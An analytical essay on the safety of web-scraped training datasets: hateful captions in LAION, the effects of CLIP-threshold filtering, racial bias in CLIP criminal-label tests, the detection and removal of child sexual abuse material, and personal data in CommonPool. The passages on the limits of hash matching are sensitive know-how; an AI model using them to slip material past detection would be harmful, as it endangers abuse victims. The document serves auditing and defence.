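LAION gave each image-text pair in LAION-2B-en a safety score from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe) and suggested discarding pairs that scored 0.5 or more. The scoring software examined only the image, and it correctly classified 96.1% of 3,000 images that people had labelled.

Birhane and colleagues found that about 6.3% of the pairs this filter would discard had a caption with a hateful score above 0.5, compared with 0.24% of the pairs it would keep. Hateful text is therefore much more common beside explicit pictures, but most of it remains after filtering because the filter keeps far more pairs than it discards. If the hate content rate before filtering was 0.344%, roughly seven in ten of the hateful captions survive, or about 5.5 million across the dataset.

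The researchers read some of the surviving captions and found descriptions of sexual violence against women attached to inoffensive images. A person checking only the images would also have approved those pairs. Birhane and colleagues recommend filtering on both the image and the text, but warn that filters can also erase marginalised groups' language, as the word list used for C4 did.

### What else changed between the two datasets

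Birhane and colleagues conclude from the comparison that "scale exacerbates hateful content". But the datasets also differed in how they were filtered. LAION's curators kept pairs with a CLIP score of at least 0.30 in LAION-400M and lowered the threshold to 0.28 for LAION-2B-en. When they released LAION-400M, they wrote that 0.28 or 0.29 had also seemed acceptable in many cases, but that they chose the more conservative 0.30 after further inspection. Birhane and colleagues mention the lower threshold as a possible cause of the higher rate, and suggest that LAION may also have drawn more heavily on low-quality parts of Common Crawl.

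The lower threshold could explain the whole difference even if the rest of the data were unchanged. Suppose that a third of LAION-2B-en scored between 0.28 and 0.30, and that the other two-thirds had the same hate content rate as LAION-400M. The lower-scoring third would then need a rate of about 0.44%, roughly 1.5 times that of the rest, to bring the average up to 0.344%. That is quite possible, since abusive captions often describe their images poorly.

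Anyone with the sampled captions could easily test this by dropping the LAION-2B-en captions with CLIP scores below 0.30 and recalculating the rate. *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the audit, lists the CLIP score among the columns in LAION's files. If the rate fell to about 0.298%, the threshold would be the likely explanation. If it stayed near 0.344%, the cause would lie elsewhere, perhaps in the pages LAION had crawled.

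A second weakness is that one program, pysentimiento, did all the scoring. The earlier version prints five example captions with scores that would all count as failures. One is a joke that a man should burn his trousers, and another is a slogan for a personalised T-shirt. If pysentimiento wrongly failed one harmless caption in a thousand, its mistakes would make up a third of LAION-400M's rate. A dataset with more slogans from online shops could then appear more hateful without containing more hatred. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on a single tool and ask others to repeat the work with different ones.

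Duplicates also complicate the rate of hateful captions, because it counts a caption every time it appears. According to one study, nearly 30% of the pairs in LAION-2B-en are duplicates.

Finally, the comparison covers only two datasets. The 160 files make the estimate of each dataset's rate very precise, but they all come from those two datasets, so they cannot show whether a third, even larger one would have a higher or lower rate.

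### What a clean experiment would hold fixed

Size alone does not change the share of hateful captions in a dataset, since a random tenth of the dataset has the same expected share as the whole. The share changes only if the extra pairs come from different sources or pass through different filters. Pursuing a bigger dataset could therefore raise the share if it leads curators to use worse sources or looser filters. Birhane and colleagues suspect that LAION lowered its threshold to get past five billion pairs, but the curators did not give that reason.

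A clean experiment would start from one crawl and keep the language, deduplication and safety filters fixed. Researchers would first vary only the CLIP threshold, then hold it fixed and add more of the web. They would do this at several dataset sizes, score the captions with more than one program, and have people check samples of both the failed and the passed captions. CommonPool is a reasonable place to try the threshold test because it includes a CLIP score for every image-text pair, although its curators had already removed captions that their toxicity classifier flagged.

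Google's study of WebLI-100B, by Wang and colleagues, comes closest to this design because its smaller datasets were random samples of the largest. However, it examined the trained models and did not measure hateful captions. It found that the models' bias toward the label "male" was about as strong with one billion image-text pairs as with a hundred billion.

### Photographs of faces and the label "criminal"

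Comparing models trained on the two LAION datasets might show whether the larger dataset does more damage. The 2023 preprint included a first such test, using only ViT-L/14, the largest model design then available for both. Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, repeated the test with smaller designs and got results in opposite directions.

They used the Chicago Face Database, which has standardised portraits of 597 people in identical grey T-shirts. The people had consented, been paid and chosen their own race and gender categories. For each portrait, a CLIP model picked the best match among eight phrases, which began "a photo of" and ended with "a human being", "an animal", "a gorilla", "a chimpanzee", "an orangutan", "a thief", "a criminal" or "a suspicious person". All the labels except "human being" came from a test that OpenAI had run on its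 original CLIP model.

The table shows the share of portraits labelled "criminal", first by the models trained on LAION-400M and then by those trained on LAION-2B-en. The two ViT-B designs each have about 150 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and ViT-L/14 has 428 million.

| Group | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 89% → 49% | 99% → 80% | 12% → 77% |
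| Latino men | 84% → 38% | 98% → 51% | 2% → 71% |
| White men | 63% → 27% | 89% → 33% | 8% → 61% |
| Asian men | 42% → 10% | 89% → 10% | 0% → 29% |
| Black women | 44% → 33% | 81% → 8% | 21% → 41% |
| Latina women | 21% → 14% | 16% → 1% | 4% → 39% |
| White women | 13% → 21% | 9% → 1% | 2% → 23% |
| Asian women | 7% → 2% | 11% → 0% | 0% → 7% |

With the larger dataset, the label became more common for every group in ViT-L/14 but rarer for every group in the smaller models, except White women in ViT-B/16. If the preprint had tested either of the smaller models instead, its results would have supported the opposite conclusion.

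With the larger dataset, ViT-L/14's use of "criminal" for Black men rose by 63 percentage points, according to the researchers' summary, while "suspicious person" fell by 65, so the model mostly replaced one insulting label with another. Its results for women worsened more clearly, since "human being" fell by 56 points for White women, 41 for Latina women and 15 for Black women. In both smaller designs, "human being" became more common for all eight groups.

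The share of people a model labels as criminals can also fall while the gap between groups grows. With the smaller dataset, ViT-B/32 labelled almost all the Black men and 89% of the White men as criminals, a difference of 10 points. With the larger one, the rates were 80% and 33%, a difference of 46 points. Whether the larger dataset made this model less racist therefore depends on whether one measures how often it applies the label or how unequally.

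Birhane and colleagues describe their evidence as 14 models, but only three model designs were trained on both datasets, and some of the 14 are successive snapshots of one training run. The amount of training probably differed too. The LAION-400M versions were trained on about 13 billion examples, passing through the dataset 31 or 32 times, while the LAION-2B-en versions, judging by their names, were trained on 32 billion or more. The researchers concede that such settings probably influenced the results, and that a different choice of labels, wording or model could reverse them. They still attribute the harm in ViT-L/14 to the larger dataset, but three comparisons with mixed results are not enough to support that conclusion.

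A wider comparison suggests that the choice of dataset matters more than its size. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, tested 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets. They measured how much more closely each model associated one group than another with pleasant words and pictures, comparing groups by race, gender and age, as well as harmless pairs such as flowers and insects. The choice of dataset had a significant effect on the strength of these associations, but neither dataset size nor model size did.

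The associations were strongest in models trained on data that a neural network had selected for performance, weaker with LAION's datasets, and weakest with CC12M, whose curators had replaced personal names with a generic word. Ghate and colleagues take this as a sign that filtering for performance makes bias worse. Part of the effect may be harmless. A more accurate model should also learn that people prefer flowers to insects, and the more accurate models in the study did show that association more strongly.

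Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, trace bias to particular combinations of images and words. They used software to find nearly 200 million people in the dataset's pictures and label each one's apparent gender and ethnicity. Men, and people labeled Black or Middle Eastern, appeared with crime-related text more often than expected from their numbers. A simple linear formula based on how often each gender appeared with particular words predicted 60% to 70% of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion models. The ethnicity labels are much less certain than the gender labels, because two people who checked a sample often disagreed about ethnicity, with each other nearly as often as with the software.

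### How a CLIP threshold works

LAION's filter keeps an image-text pair if its CLIP score reaches a set threshold. LAION lowered that threshold between LAION-400M and LAION-2B-en, so a pair scoring 0.29 would fail the filter for the first dataset but pass it for the second.

A CLIP score threshold has no fixed meaning, because different CLIP models give different scores to the same image-text pair. Keeping the best-scoring 30% of CommonPool requires a threshold of 0.281 with the ViT-B/32 model and 0.243 with ViT-L/14. A curator can also fix the percentage and let it determine the threshold, as DataComp did. The filter then keeps the same share of the data however good or bad the raw data is.

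CLIP scores can also be high for reasons that curators never intended. *Filter Like You Test* (2025) describes an earlier study, *T-MARS*, which found that a pair scores well if the caption's words are printed in the image, even though such pairs do little to improve a model. A picture of a racist slogan with the slogan as its caption should therefore pass easily. The T-MARS researchers masked the printed words before calculating the score. Others have replaced the ordinary CLIP model with one adjusted on carefully chosen data, or have scored the image and the text separately as well as together.

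Curators have used CLIP to decide the contents of datasets behind widely used image generators, although OpenAI did not design the model as a filter. *Who's in and who's out?* points out that OpenAI's documentation for CLIP described any deployed use as out of scope.

### Whose pictures the filter drops from CommonPool

*Who's in and who's out?* audits what a CLIP threshold discards. It applies the 30% rule with ViT-L/14 to the smallest release of CommonPool, which has 12.8 million pairs, and compares pass rates, the percentage of each kind of pair that survives.

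The largest measured differences were between languages. English made up 35.5% of a sample of 100,000 captions and had a pass rate of 48%. Since 30% of all pairs passed, the rate for other languages combined must have been about 20%, and filtering would have raised English from about a third of the data to more than half. Spanish, Dutch and French had higher pass rates than most non-Western languages. A gap like this is unsurprising in a model trained on English captions, but LAION also used CLIP filtering to build its multilingual data. Pairs from non-Western web domains had lower pass rates too, and some of that gap remained among pairs with English text.

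To see how filtering affected pictures of people, they ran Amazon's face-analysis software on 100,000 pictures and studied the roughly 11,000 in which it found exactly one face. There were 42% more pictures of men than of women before filtering and 64% more afterwards. A second method, which grouped faces by their similarity to the Chicago portraits, showed a smaller effect in the same direction, with 28% of pictures of men and 25% of pictures of women passing the filter. Pictures of older women passed less often than pictures of men of the same age, but among the youngest people, pictures of males passed less often.

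The researchers call this pattern exclusion amplification, because the filter removes a larger share of the groups that were already scarce. Their results on race don't fit it well. Two-thirds of the faces were grouped as White, but faces grouped as Black or Latino passed the filter at higher rates. Those grouped as Asian had the lowest pass rate.

Captions with words such as "lesbian", "gay" or "transgender" had much lower pass rates than captions with other identity terms. Captions containing "woman" or "women" had a pass rate of 61%, twice the average, although pictures of women's faces did worse than pictures of men's. Some word combinations followed stereotypes. "Queen" and "girl" raised pass rates more in captions that mentioned women, and "technology" and "career" raised them more in captions that mentioned men.

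The filter strongly favoured commercial pictures. Stock-photo websites had the highest pass rate of any category, 20 percentage points above the next. Teachers Pay Teachers, where teachers sell worksheets to one another, was among the 20 websites with the highest rates, and major American and British news sites also had high pass rates. Such sites tend to have careful captions because their business is selling or publishing pictures. Selecting for accurate captions therefore also selects pictures whose owners are especially likely to object to free use.

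These figures show what the filter did, but not why. A group may have a low pass rate because its pictures come from websites with poor alt-text, and the researchers say they cannot separate this from bias in CLIP. The gender, age and race categories are also guesses by software. The cause makes little difference to people missing from the dataset, but it matters to a curator who wants to fix the problem, because better captions would help if the cause is poor alt-text and a different filter would help if it is bias in CLIP.

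The audit also provides indirect evidence about LAION's lower threshold. Among about 400,000 pairs from websites that the researchers could categorise, they found 211 with sexually explicit captions, all of which had passed CommonPool's safety filters. The CLIP filter let through 11 of the 211, or 5%, compared with 30% of pairs in general. If hateful captions behave in the same way, a lower threshold would admit proportionally more of them. Pairs from explicit websites as a whole passed the CLIP filter more often, at 1,038 of 4,104, or about a quarter. The researchers chose not to look at the pictures.

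### What a looser or tighter filter costs

A looser filter leaves more pairs to vet. Each extra percentage point of CommonPool it keeps adds 128 million pairs, which would take one person about 178 working years to check at ten seconds each. Keeping 30% of the pool would require about 5,300 working years. Judging by the explicit captions, the pairs just below a threshold may also be worse on average than those above it.

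A tighter filter reduces that work by removing pairs that nobody has examined, but it removes some kinds of content more than others. A curator who raises the threshold to keep out abusive captions will also discard a disproportionate share of non-English text and of captions that mention gay people. Nobody has to decide on these exclusions or document them. DataComp's creators chose the 30% rule because it improved accuracy on a set of tests, and LAION's chose 0.30 by judging how well the captions fitted the pictures. These thresholds also partly determined how many women and Telugu speakers the datasets include, though neither group set out to decide this.

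Using separate filters for separate problems would ease the conflict. A CLIP score measures how well a caption fits its image, so it is a poor tool for finding hateful content. A curator who also runs a hate classifier has less reason to raise the CLIP threshold. Birhane and colleagues propose that curators publish the raw scores from several detectors and describe what each possible threshold removes. A developer making a tool to illustrate children's stories could then filter more strictly than one producing stock photographs. However, this approach leaves the harmful pairs in the published index and relies on every user to remove them.

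Curators can document a threshold's effects with much less work than vetting the pairs would take. The language results for CommonPool needed a sample of only 100,000 captions, which software sorted. A curator could publish a similar table of pass rates, by language, website and identity term, with every release. Curators have to make this comparison while they still have the rejected pairs. LAION published only the pairs that passed, so nobody outside the project can measure what its filter excluded.

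## Whether illegal images can be found among billions of links

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is the hardest test of vetting at scale. Each photograph records a crime against a child, and every new copy harms the victim again. A curator can estimate how many captions are hateful by reading a sample, but sampling doesn't work for CSAM. Possessing it is illegal, so an ordinary researcher may not open a suspect file even to check it. It is also so rare in web datasets that a sample of ordinary size will almost never contain any.

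### One item in 5.8 million

In December 2023 an investigation at Stanford University reported 1,008 confirmed items of this kind in LAION-5B, or one for every 5.8 million image-text pairs. If that were the true rate *p*, the chance that a random sample of *n* pairs contains at least one would be

chance = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

An auditor would need a sample of about 17 million pairs for a 95% chance of finding at least one illegal image. At ten seconds a pair, one person would take 24 working years to check the sample and would find three illegal images on average. Estimating the total to within 20% either way would take about 100 finds, which means examining 580 million pairs, a tenth of the dataset. Finding nothing in a smaller sample is weak evidence that the dataset is clean, because 84% of samples of a million pairs would contain no illegal images.

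Auditors therefore use classifiers to score every image and follow up only on the highest-scoring ones. On its own, this still leaves far too many candidates. Suppose a classifier catches every illegal image and wrongly flags one harmless image in a thousand. In LAION-5B, it would flag about 5.85 million harmless images along with the 1,008 illegal ones, and someone would have to tell them apart.

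Auditors search for illegal images mainly by hash matching. Child-protection organisations that may lawfully examine abuse images compute a fingerprint, or hash, of each one and share the hashes with companies and researchers. An auditor can then identify a known illegal image without anyone opening it, by checking whether its hash is on the list. The lists can hold cryptographic or perceptual hashes, though perceptual ones produce some false matches. Auditors can't use either kind to find an image that no organisation has examined yet.

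### What the Stanford study counted

In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) combined both kinds of hash with classifiers. He was then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied abuse of online platforms. In the interview *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023), he said the work began around September 2023, after an outsider who suspected illegal content in the dataset had failed to get anyone to act.

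The researchers first used software to select the images most likely to be illegal. They sent the addresses of these images to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches an image, computes a perceptual hash and compares it with the hashes of known abuse images. Thiel recalled a default limit of about five requests a second, at which checking all of LAION-5B would have taken 37 years. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity with authority to examine such material, checked the matches and the unmatched images that a classifier had rated as suspicious. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* states that the researchers viewed no abuse images themselves.

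Published accounts of the result give different numbers, mainly because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 3,226 | Suspected instances |
| 1,008 | Suspected instances that an outside organisation validated |
| "Many hundreds" | Instances of already known material |
| "Thousands" | Illegal images that a full copy downloaded in late 2023 would hold |

The first two figures come from *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*, an article by 404 Media, which had the study before publication. The 1,008 are part of the 3,226. The other 2,218 were not all false alarms, since checkers could also leave a case open when they couldn't judge a person's age. Some uncertainty remains even in the validated group, which includes items classed as "likely" abuse material. Stanford's repository records seven modifications to the report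 between 21 December 2023 and 23 April 2024, so articles written at different times may draw on different versions.

All these counts miss images that had already disappeared. About 30% of the addresses the researchers checked were dead. If dead links had led to illegal images as often as live ones, the 1,008 validated images would correspond to about 1,440 in the original dataset. Thiel expected illegal images to vanish faster than others, and told Hendrix his "gut feeling" was that the total was two to five times what the study had found.

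### How LAION withdrew and repaired the dataset

LAION took its datasets down on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published. LAION (2023) stressed that it had distributed only links and had filtered them for illegal content. After speaking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, it also reported that European privacy law required immediate deletion of the abuse material.

LAION later complained that it had learned of the findings from Bloomberg one day before their release, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. It contrasted this with computer security, where researchers normally tell the maker of faulty software before they tell the press. The complaint has some force, because earlier notice would have let LAION withdraw the index sooner, and every download in the meantime created another copy that nobody could recall. Stanford did report the image addresses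 to child-protection organisations, which could ask the websites to remove the pictures, but people could still download the index. However, LAION's leaders had discussed the possibility of such material in their datasets as early as 2021, according to 404 Media.

LAION took eight months to repair the dataset. It obtained lists totalling 16.2 million hashes from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, and the Canadian Centre. Thiel supplied a much shorter list. LAION staff did not have to open any suspect images, because they compared the lists with hashes LAION had computed for LAION-5B in early 2023. LAION had computed those hashes to stop anyone from corrupting the dataset by swapping the pictures behind its links.

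| Source of the list | Hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Internet Watch Foundation | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Stanford | 3,114 | 1,714 |

The matches add up to 2,861, but LAION removed 2,236 links, which implies that 625 of the matches were repeats of links found through another list. (It also removed 399 links to children's ordinary photographs that Human Rights Watch had reported.)

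As Thiel had pointed out, removing only those links would have turned the dataset's public change log into a directory of abuse images. So LAION also removed about 65 million pairs that a precautionary filter flagged as risky, roughly 29,000 for every match. The illegal links are hidden among them, so owners of old copies can delete the whole group without learning which links were illegal. In August 2024 LAION released the result as Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion pairs. A stricter version removes about 176 million pairs, including most of the explicit images.

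Much of this work could have been done before the first release. The curators had to download every image to compute its CLIP score, so they could have computed a hash then too. Thiel told Hendrix that if the curators had consulted a child-safety organisation, they could have removed all the known images during collection. LAION relied on its own classifier and word lists instead. It now advises anyone who collects images from the web to obtain hash lists from expert organisations, because filters alone are not reliable enough.

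### Whether 2,236 is an upper bound

LAION calls 2,236 a "strict upper bound" on the links to potential abuse material known to its two partner organisations in July 2024. It reasons that fewer links still lead to an illegal image, because many of the matched links are probably dead. Elsewhere in the same announcement, it calls 2,236 an upper boundary for suspected links in the original dataset, without limiting the figure to material its partners knew about, and says that the result refutes claims of many thousands.

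LAION's check could not rule out illegal images in the dataset. It matched exact hashes, which miss any picture that a website has resized or re-saved, and the lists it checked against contained only images that somebody had already found and recorded. The British government acknowledges the same limit for scans of travellers' phones at the border in its factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Software that looks for known images will miss new ones that nobody has added to the database.

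LAION's own figures suggest that the large lists missed many of the links. The two charities' 16.2 million hashes produced at most 1,147 matches. At least 1,089 of the removed links, nearly half, therefore matched only Stanford's list of 3,114 hashes, which came from people who had searched this dataset. Of the hashes on Stanford's list, 1,400 matched nothing. If they came from images found in LAION-5B, as seems likely, exact matching failed on nearly half of the images Stanford had listed, perhaps because the files had changed between two downloads.

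Ecologists have a method for estimating a population from two incomplete searches. They mark the animals they catch the first time, and count how many in a second catch already have marks. For catches of *n*₁ and *n*₂ animals with *m* in both, the estimated total is

*N* ≈ *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*

Treating the charities' 1,147 matches as the first sample and Stanford's 1,714 as the second, with 625 in both, gives an estimated total of about 3,100. The method assumes independent searches, but Stanford also used lists of known images, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Stanford's list may also contain some innocent pictures, which would make the estimate too high. The calculation is too rough to replace LAION's number, but it doesn't support the idea that LAION had found everything.

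The number of dead links matters less than LAION implies. Nobody can download an illegal image from a dead link today, but a developer who downloaded the images in 2022 may have received it while it was still online. For models trained then, the count of illegal images should include those that have since disappeared.

None of this shows that the true number of illegal images is enormous, and Thiel thought it was "not massively bigger" than what he had detected. But to set an upper limit on the amount of unknown material, authorised people would have to examine a random sample of many millions of images, and neither LAION nor Stanford has reported arranging this.

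### Copies already downloaded and models already trained

The repair did not change copies that people had already made. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded all the images "absolutely" had abuse material unless they had taken extraordinary steps to avoid it. Their legal position is unclear. He told Hendrix that the laws were written for deliberate possession and do not really address someone who holds a thousand illegal images among almost six billion files.

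Deleting a picture from a dataset also doesn't change models already trained on it. Early versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on a broad selection of LAION-5B that included explicit images. Thiel estimated that users had built thousands of models on version 1.5, many of them to produce explicit pictures. His report recommended that platforms stop distributing models based on version 1.5 without added safety measures. He thought most of the harm came from the models rather than the datasets, but at the end of December 2023 he knew of no platform that had removed any models.

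It is harder to say how much the abuse images contributed to that harm. A model that has learned what children and adult sexual activity look like may combine the two without having been trained on an abuse image. Thiel allows for this and concludes only that the illegal images probably had some additional influence. Thiel is more concerned about images that recur in the dataset, since repetition can reinforce the likeness of a particular victim.

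If models produce abuse images mainly by combining concepts they learned separately, removing a few thousand links will not make them safe, and developers would have to remove whole categories of harmless or legal images. Thiel suggested excluding either explicit material or pictures of children, but even that may not be enough. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) describes preliminary work by Elissa Redmiles of Georgetown University and her colleagues. They filtered out about 94% of the training images for a concept such as "child", and the model could still produce a child wearing glasses.

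In 2022, Stability AI filtered explicit images as a whole category out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2. Some users objected, and the model was much less popular than those before and after it. Researchers later found that a more recent version produced explicit images more often than version 2, according to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026). The filtering therefore seems to have somewhat reduced explicit output, and the company's later models lost part of that reduction.

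The better reason to remove known abuse images is that the people in them have a right not to have images of their abuse copied to every laboratory that downloads a dataset. This reason holds whether or not the images change what a model can do.

### NudeNet, a smaller dataset with a higher rate

NudeNet is a collection of more than 700,000 images from social media, image hosts and pornographic websites. Researchers use it to train software that detects nudity, and other curators use such software to clean their data. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports that NudeNet contains nearly 680 images that the charity knows or suspects to be abuse material or other harmful pictures of minors. More than 120 show victims whom the authorities have identified or know of.

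The rate in the dataset covered by the Canadian count is about one in 1,000, thousands of times higher than the confirmed rate in LAION-5B. The two rates are not strictly comparable, since the Canadian count covers a wider category and includes suspected images. But the difference is far too large for definitions to explain, and it results from where the pictures were collected. A random sample of about 3,100 images from the smaller dataset would have had a 95% chance of including at least one of the images counted. One person spending ten seconds on each image could have reviewed that entire dataset in about a year.

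NudeNet nevertheless stayed available on Academic Torrents, a site for sharing research data, from June 2019 until the charity sent a removal notice. The charity found more than 250 academic works that had cited the dataset, used it, or used a classifier trained on it. It examined 50 of these more closely and found that 13 had used the images and 29 had used the classifier or model. The charity searched the dataset with image matching and manual review but did not look for abuse material that was new to it, so its count of such material is also incomplete.

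This suggests that size alone does not make such material hard to find. Hundreds of research projects relied on a dataset that was small enough to check and came from sources where the risk was obvious. Checking it would have required help from an organisation with hash lists and permission to look. Lloyd Richardson, the charity's director of technology, called the presence of known abuse images in such datasets "largely preventable".

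### Amazon's million reports

Amazon provides the clearest recent example of hash matching on web data before training. In January 2026, many news outlets reported that it had found large amounts of child sexual abuse material. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) described hundreds of thousands of reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American organisation that receives such reports and passes them to the police. Amazon removed the images before training but did not say where they came from.

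Amazon (2026) gave very different final numbers in a letter to Senator Charles Grassley on 22 April. Its software had flagged 1,098,047 items in 2025, and human reviewers confirmed 4,376 of them as abuse material. The other 99.6% were false positives, and Amazon withdrew those reports.

Amazon had deliberately set its software to accept loose matches. Allowing more differences between two perceptual hashes catches more altered copies but also more unrelated pictures. This makes sense for filtering training data, because a developer with billions of images loses almost nothing by discarding a million harmless ones, but it works badly for reporting crimes. Amazon sent the matches to NCMEC without reviewing them, and investigators waste time when 249 of every 250 reports are wrong. Reviewing all the matches at ten seconds each would have taken one person about a year and a half, a small expense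 for Amazon.

The reports also misled the public. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, traces the confusion to a box marked "Generative AI" on NCMEC's reporting form. Amazon ticked that box on all 380,000 of its reports from the first half of 2025, and newspapers took them as evidence of a huge number of AI-generated abuse images. Pfefferkorn points out in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that none of the reports concerned generated images. NCMEC told her that Amazon had provided neither the files nor their hashes.

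NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) describes the 1.1 million Amazon reports as containing "no actionable information". In Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon said it had warned NCMEC of this when it set up the reporting channel in 2024. By April it had supplied web addresses for the confirmed images where it had them. Investigators need an image's address to get it taken down and perhaps to find whoever posted it, so a company that discards addresses during collection makes its later reports much less useful.

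In 2025, other organisations sent NCMEC more than 12,000 reports of abuse material in AI training data. These figures can't be converted into rates, because Amazon has not disclosed how many images it scanned and NCMEC does not give the size of the other datasets.

### Allegations about data that outsiders cannot search

Stanford could examine LAION-5B because its index was public. Nobody outside xAI, Elon Musk's company (renamed SpaceXAI in July 2026), can do the same with the data behind its chatbot and image generator, Grok. On 26 August 2026, a survivor of childhood abuse sued the company in a proposed class action that could include thousands of people. She alleges that it trained Grok on images of her abuse and that Grok then generated new ones depicting her. CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos* reports that xAI did not respond to a request for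 comment. No court has ruled on the claims.

In the complaint, the plaintiff describes the company's terms of service as treating everything posted on X, the company's social network, as training material. Since abuse images have appeared on X, the plaintiff argues, Grok was probably trained on them. That is plausible, but it depends on what the company filtered out before training. The complaint also refers to well-known hash values of the plaintiff's images. A match between an old photograph and a file on X would show that a copy had circulated there, but not that the model was trained on it. A newly generated picture would normally have a different cryptographic hash from any photograph in the training data. The plaintiff may need a court order to obtain the dataset or the company's filtering records.

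A separate class action over generated images names both SpaceXAI and Stability AI. According to CyberScoop, it alleges that Stability AI released the first Stable Diffusion model knowing that its training data included abuse material. Stability AI told NPR, in the report carried by Michigan Public, that any suggestion that safety was not a top priority was "categorically wrong". There is a published examination of the dataset involved in the claim against Stability AI, but not for the claims about Grok's training.

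### Who may legally look

Britain has begun to create a legal protection for people who test whether AI systems can produce child abuse images. The government's announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (November 2025), explains that developers could not safely run such tests because creating or possessing these images is a crime. It names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible authorised testers.

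Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* came into force on 29 June 2026. It allows the Secretary of State to create defences by regulation for people whom the government authorises, and to attach conditions, but it creates no defence itself. The section defines testing as investigating whether a technology was made, or could be used, to create prohibited material. This definition fits image generators, but a researcher searching a training dataset for existing abuse images would not appear to qualify.

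The United States had no comparable federal protection when Mithani wrote in September 2025. Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its law, but this exemption is no defence against a federal charge. Thorn, a nonprofit that builds detection software, has to send its work to partners with permission to hold abuse images and wait for their answers. This slows improvements to the classifiers that dataset curators need.

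The PROACTIV AI Data Act, an American bill that Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced in July 2025, would have the national standards agency publish voluntary practices for finding, removing and reporting abuse images in scraped training data. According to congress.wiki's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025), developers and data collectors who followed them would gain conditional immunity from civil lawsuits. This immunity would not protect them from criminal prosecution.

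## Whether automatic cleaning protects the people in the data

Hash matching works for known abuse images, but nobody keeps a list of private résumés, passports or family photographs to match against. To protect the people in a dataset, a curator needs software that detects personal details without such a list. CommonPool's curators relied mainly on face blurring and ran no tool to remove names, telephone numbers or identity numbers. Hong and colleagues measured how much personal information remained.

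### Searching one pair in a thousand

In April 2025 they downloaded CommonPool's smallest release, a random sample of 12.8 million of its 12.8 billion image-text pairs, and kept the curators' default settings in the download script. Each item they found therefore represents about a thousand in the full dataset.

They first used optical character recognition to extract any words shown in the images. They then ran this text and the captions through Presidio, a Microsoft tool for detecting names, addresses, card numbers and similar details. Presidio flagged names in 1.3 million captions and in the text of 3.3 million images, and government identity numbers in about 4,100 captions and 2,800 images.

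Many of these detections were false. Presidio often mislabeled random strings of digits as identity or bank account numbers. The researchers therefore treated its output as items to check, added their own keyword searches, and counted an item only after looking at it.

This makes their counts reliable as minimums. The keyword searches were mostly in English, and people could check only a few thousand items, so the audit must have missed a great deal. Because of the false detections, a curator also can't simply delete whatever such a tool flags. Removing every pair in which Presidio detected a name would shrink the dataset by about a quarter, and many of those names are harmless. About 113,000 pairs in the sample mention a well-known person, most often Donald Trump.

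### From 3,770 candidates to 136,000 résumés

The audit's most careful estimate is of résumés. The researchers searched for terms such as "curriculum vitae" and "cover letter", leaving out obvious templates, and found 3,770 candidates, of which they could download 3,634. After they discarded images that were illegible, were not résumés or clearly described an invented person, 805 remained.

To confirm that these people existed, the researchers looked for a LinkedIn profile, Facebook page or news article with the same name and at least three matching facts, such as a job title, a university and a graduation year. They found a match for 168. Scaling that up a thousandfold gives an estimate of 168,000 images in CommonPool.

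A different random sample would have given a slightly different number. The standard error of a count of rare items is roughly its square root, which is about 13 for a count of 168. Hong and colleagues used a wider margin than usual, about 2.5 standard errors, because they were making several estimates at once:

168 ± 2.5 × 13 ≈ 136 to 200

This gives between 136,000 and 200,000 images for the whole dataset, and they report the lower figure as "at least 136,000".

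Even the upper figure is probably too low. The other 637 legible résumés may well belong to real people without public profiles. Another 14,000 or so pairs had résumé-related words in their captions, too many for the researchers to check. More than a fifth of the links in the sample, all of which worked when the curators built the dataset, were dead by 2025. However, the estimate counts images rather than people, and 20 of the 168 résumés appeared on more than one image-hosting site.

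Most of the 168 résumés gave contact details. Physical addresses appeared on 112, and at least 11 of those were home addresses. Some résumés disclosed a government identity number, a disability or a criminal record. Others disclosed other people's details, such as referees' telephone numbers and children's dates of birth.

Three services that store images for other sites supplied 134 of the 168 résumés, so the web addresses rarely show whether the job seeker uploaded the résumé or someone else copied it.

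### Identity documents, children and locations

The researchers also found pictures of driving licences, passports, social security numbers, and credit cards showing the holder's name and security code. They don't estimate how many the whole dataset contains, but a single usable card number is enough to harm its owner. They traced one social security number to a military document on a social media account in the same person's name. CommonPool's link led to a copy on a different site, so it would have kept working even if the person had deleted the original post.

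Keyword searches turned up children's passports and birth certificates, and a picture of an unconscious child in hospital, captioned with the child's full name and condition. Many such pictures came from news articles and blogs. The researchers acknowledge that the parents may have agreed to publication there, but that would not be consent to any other use.

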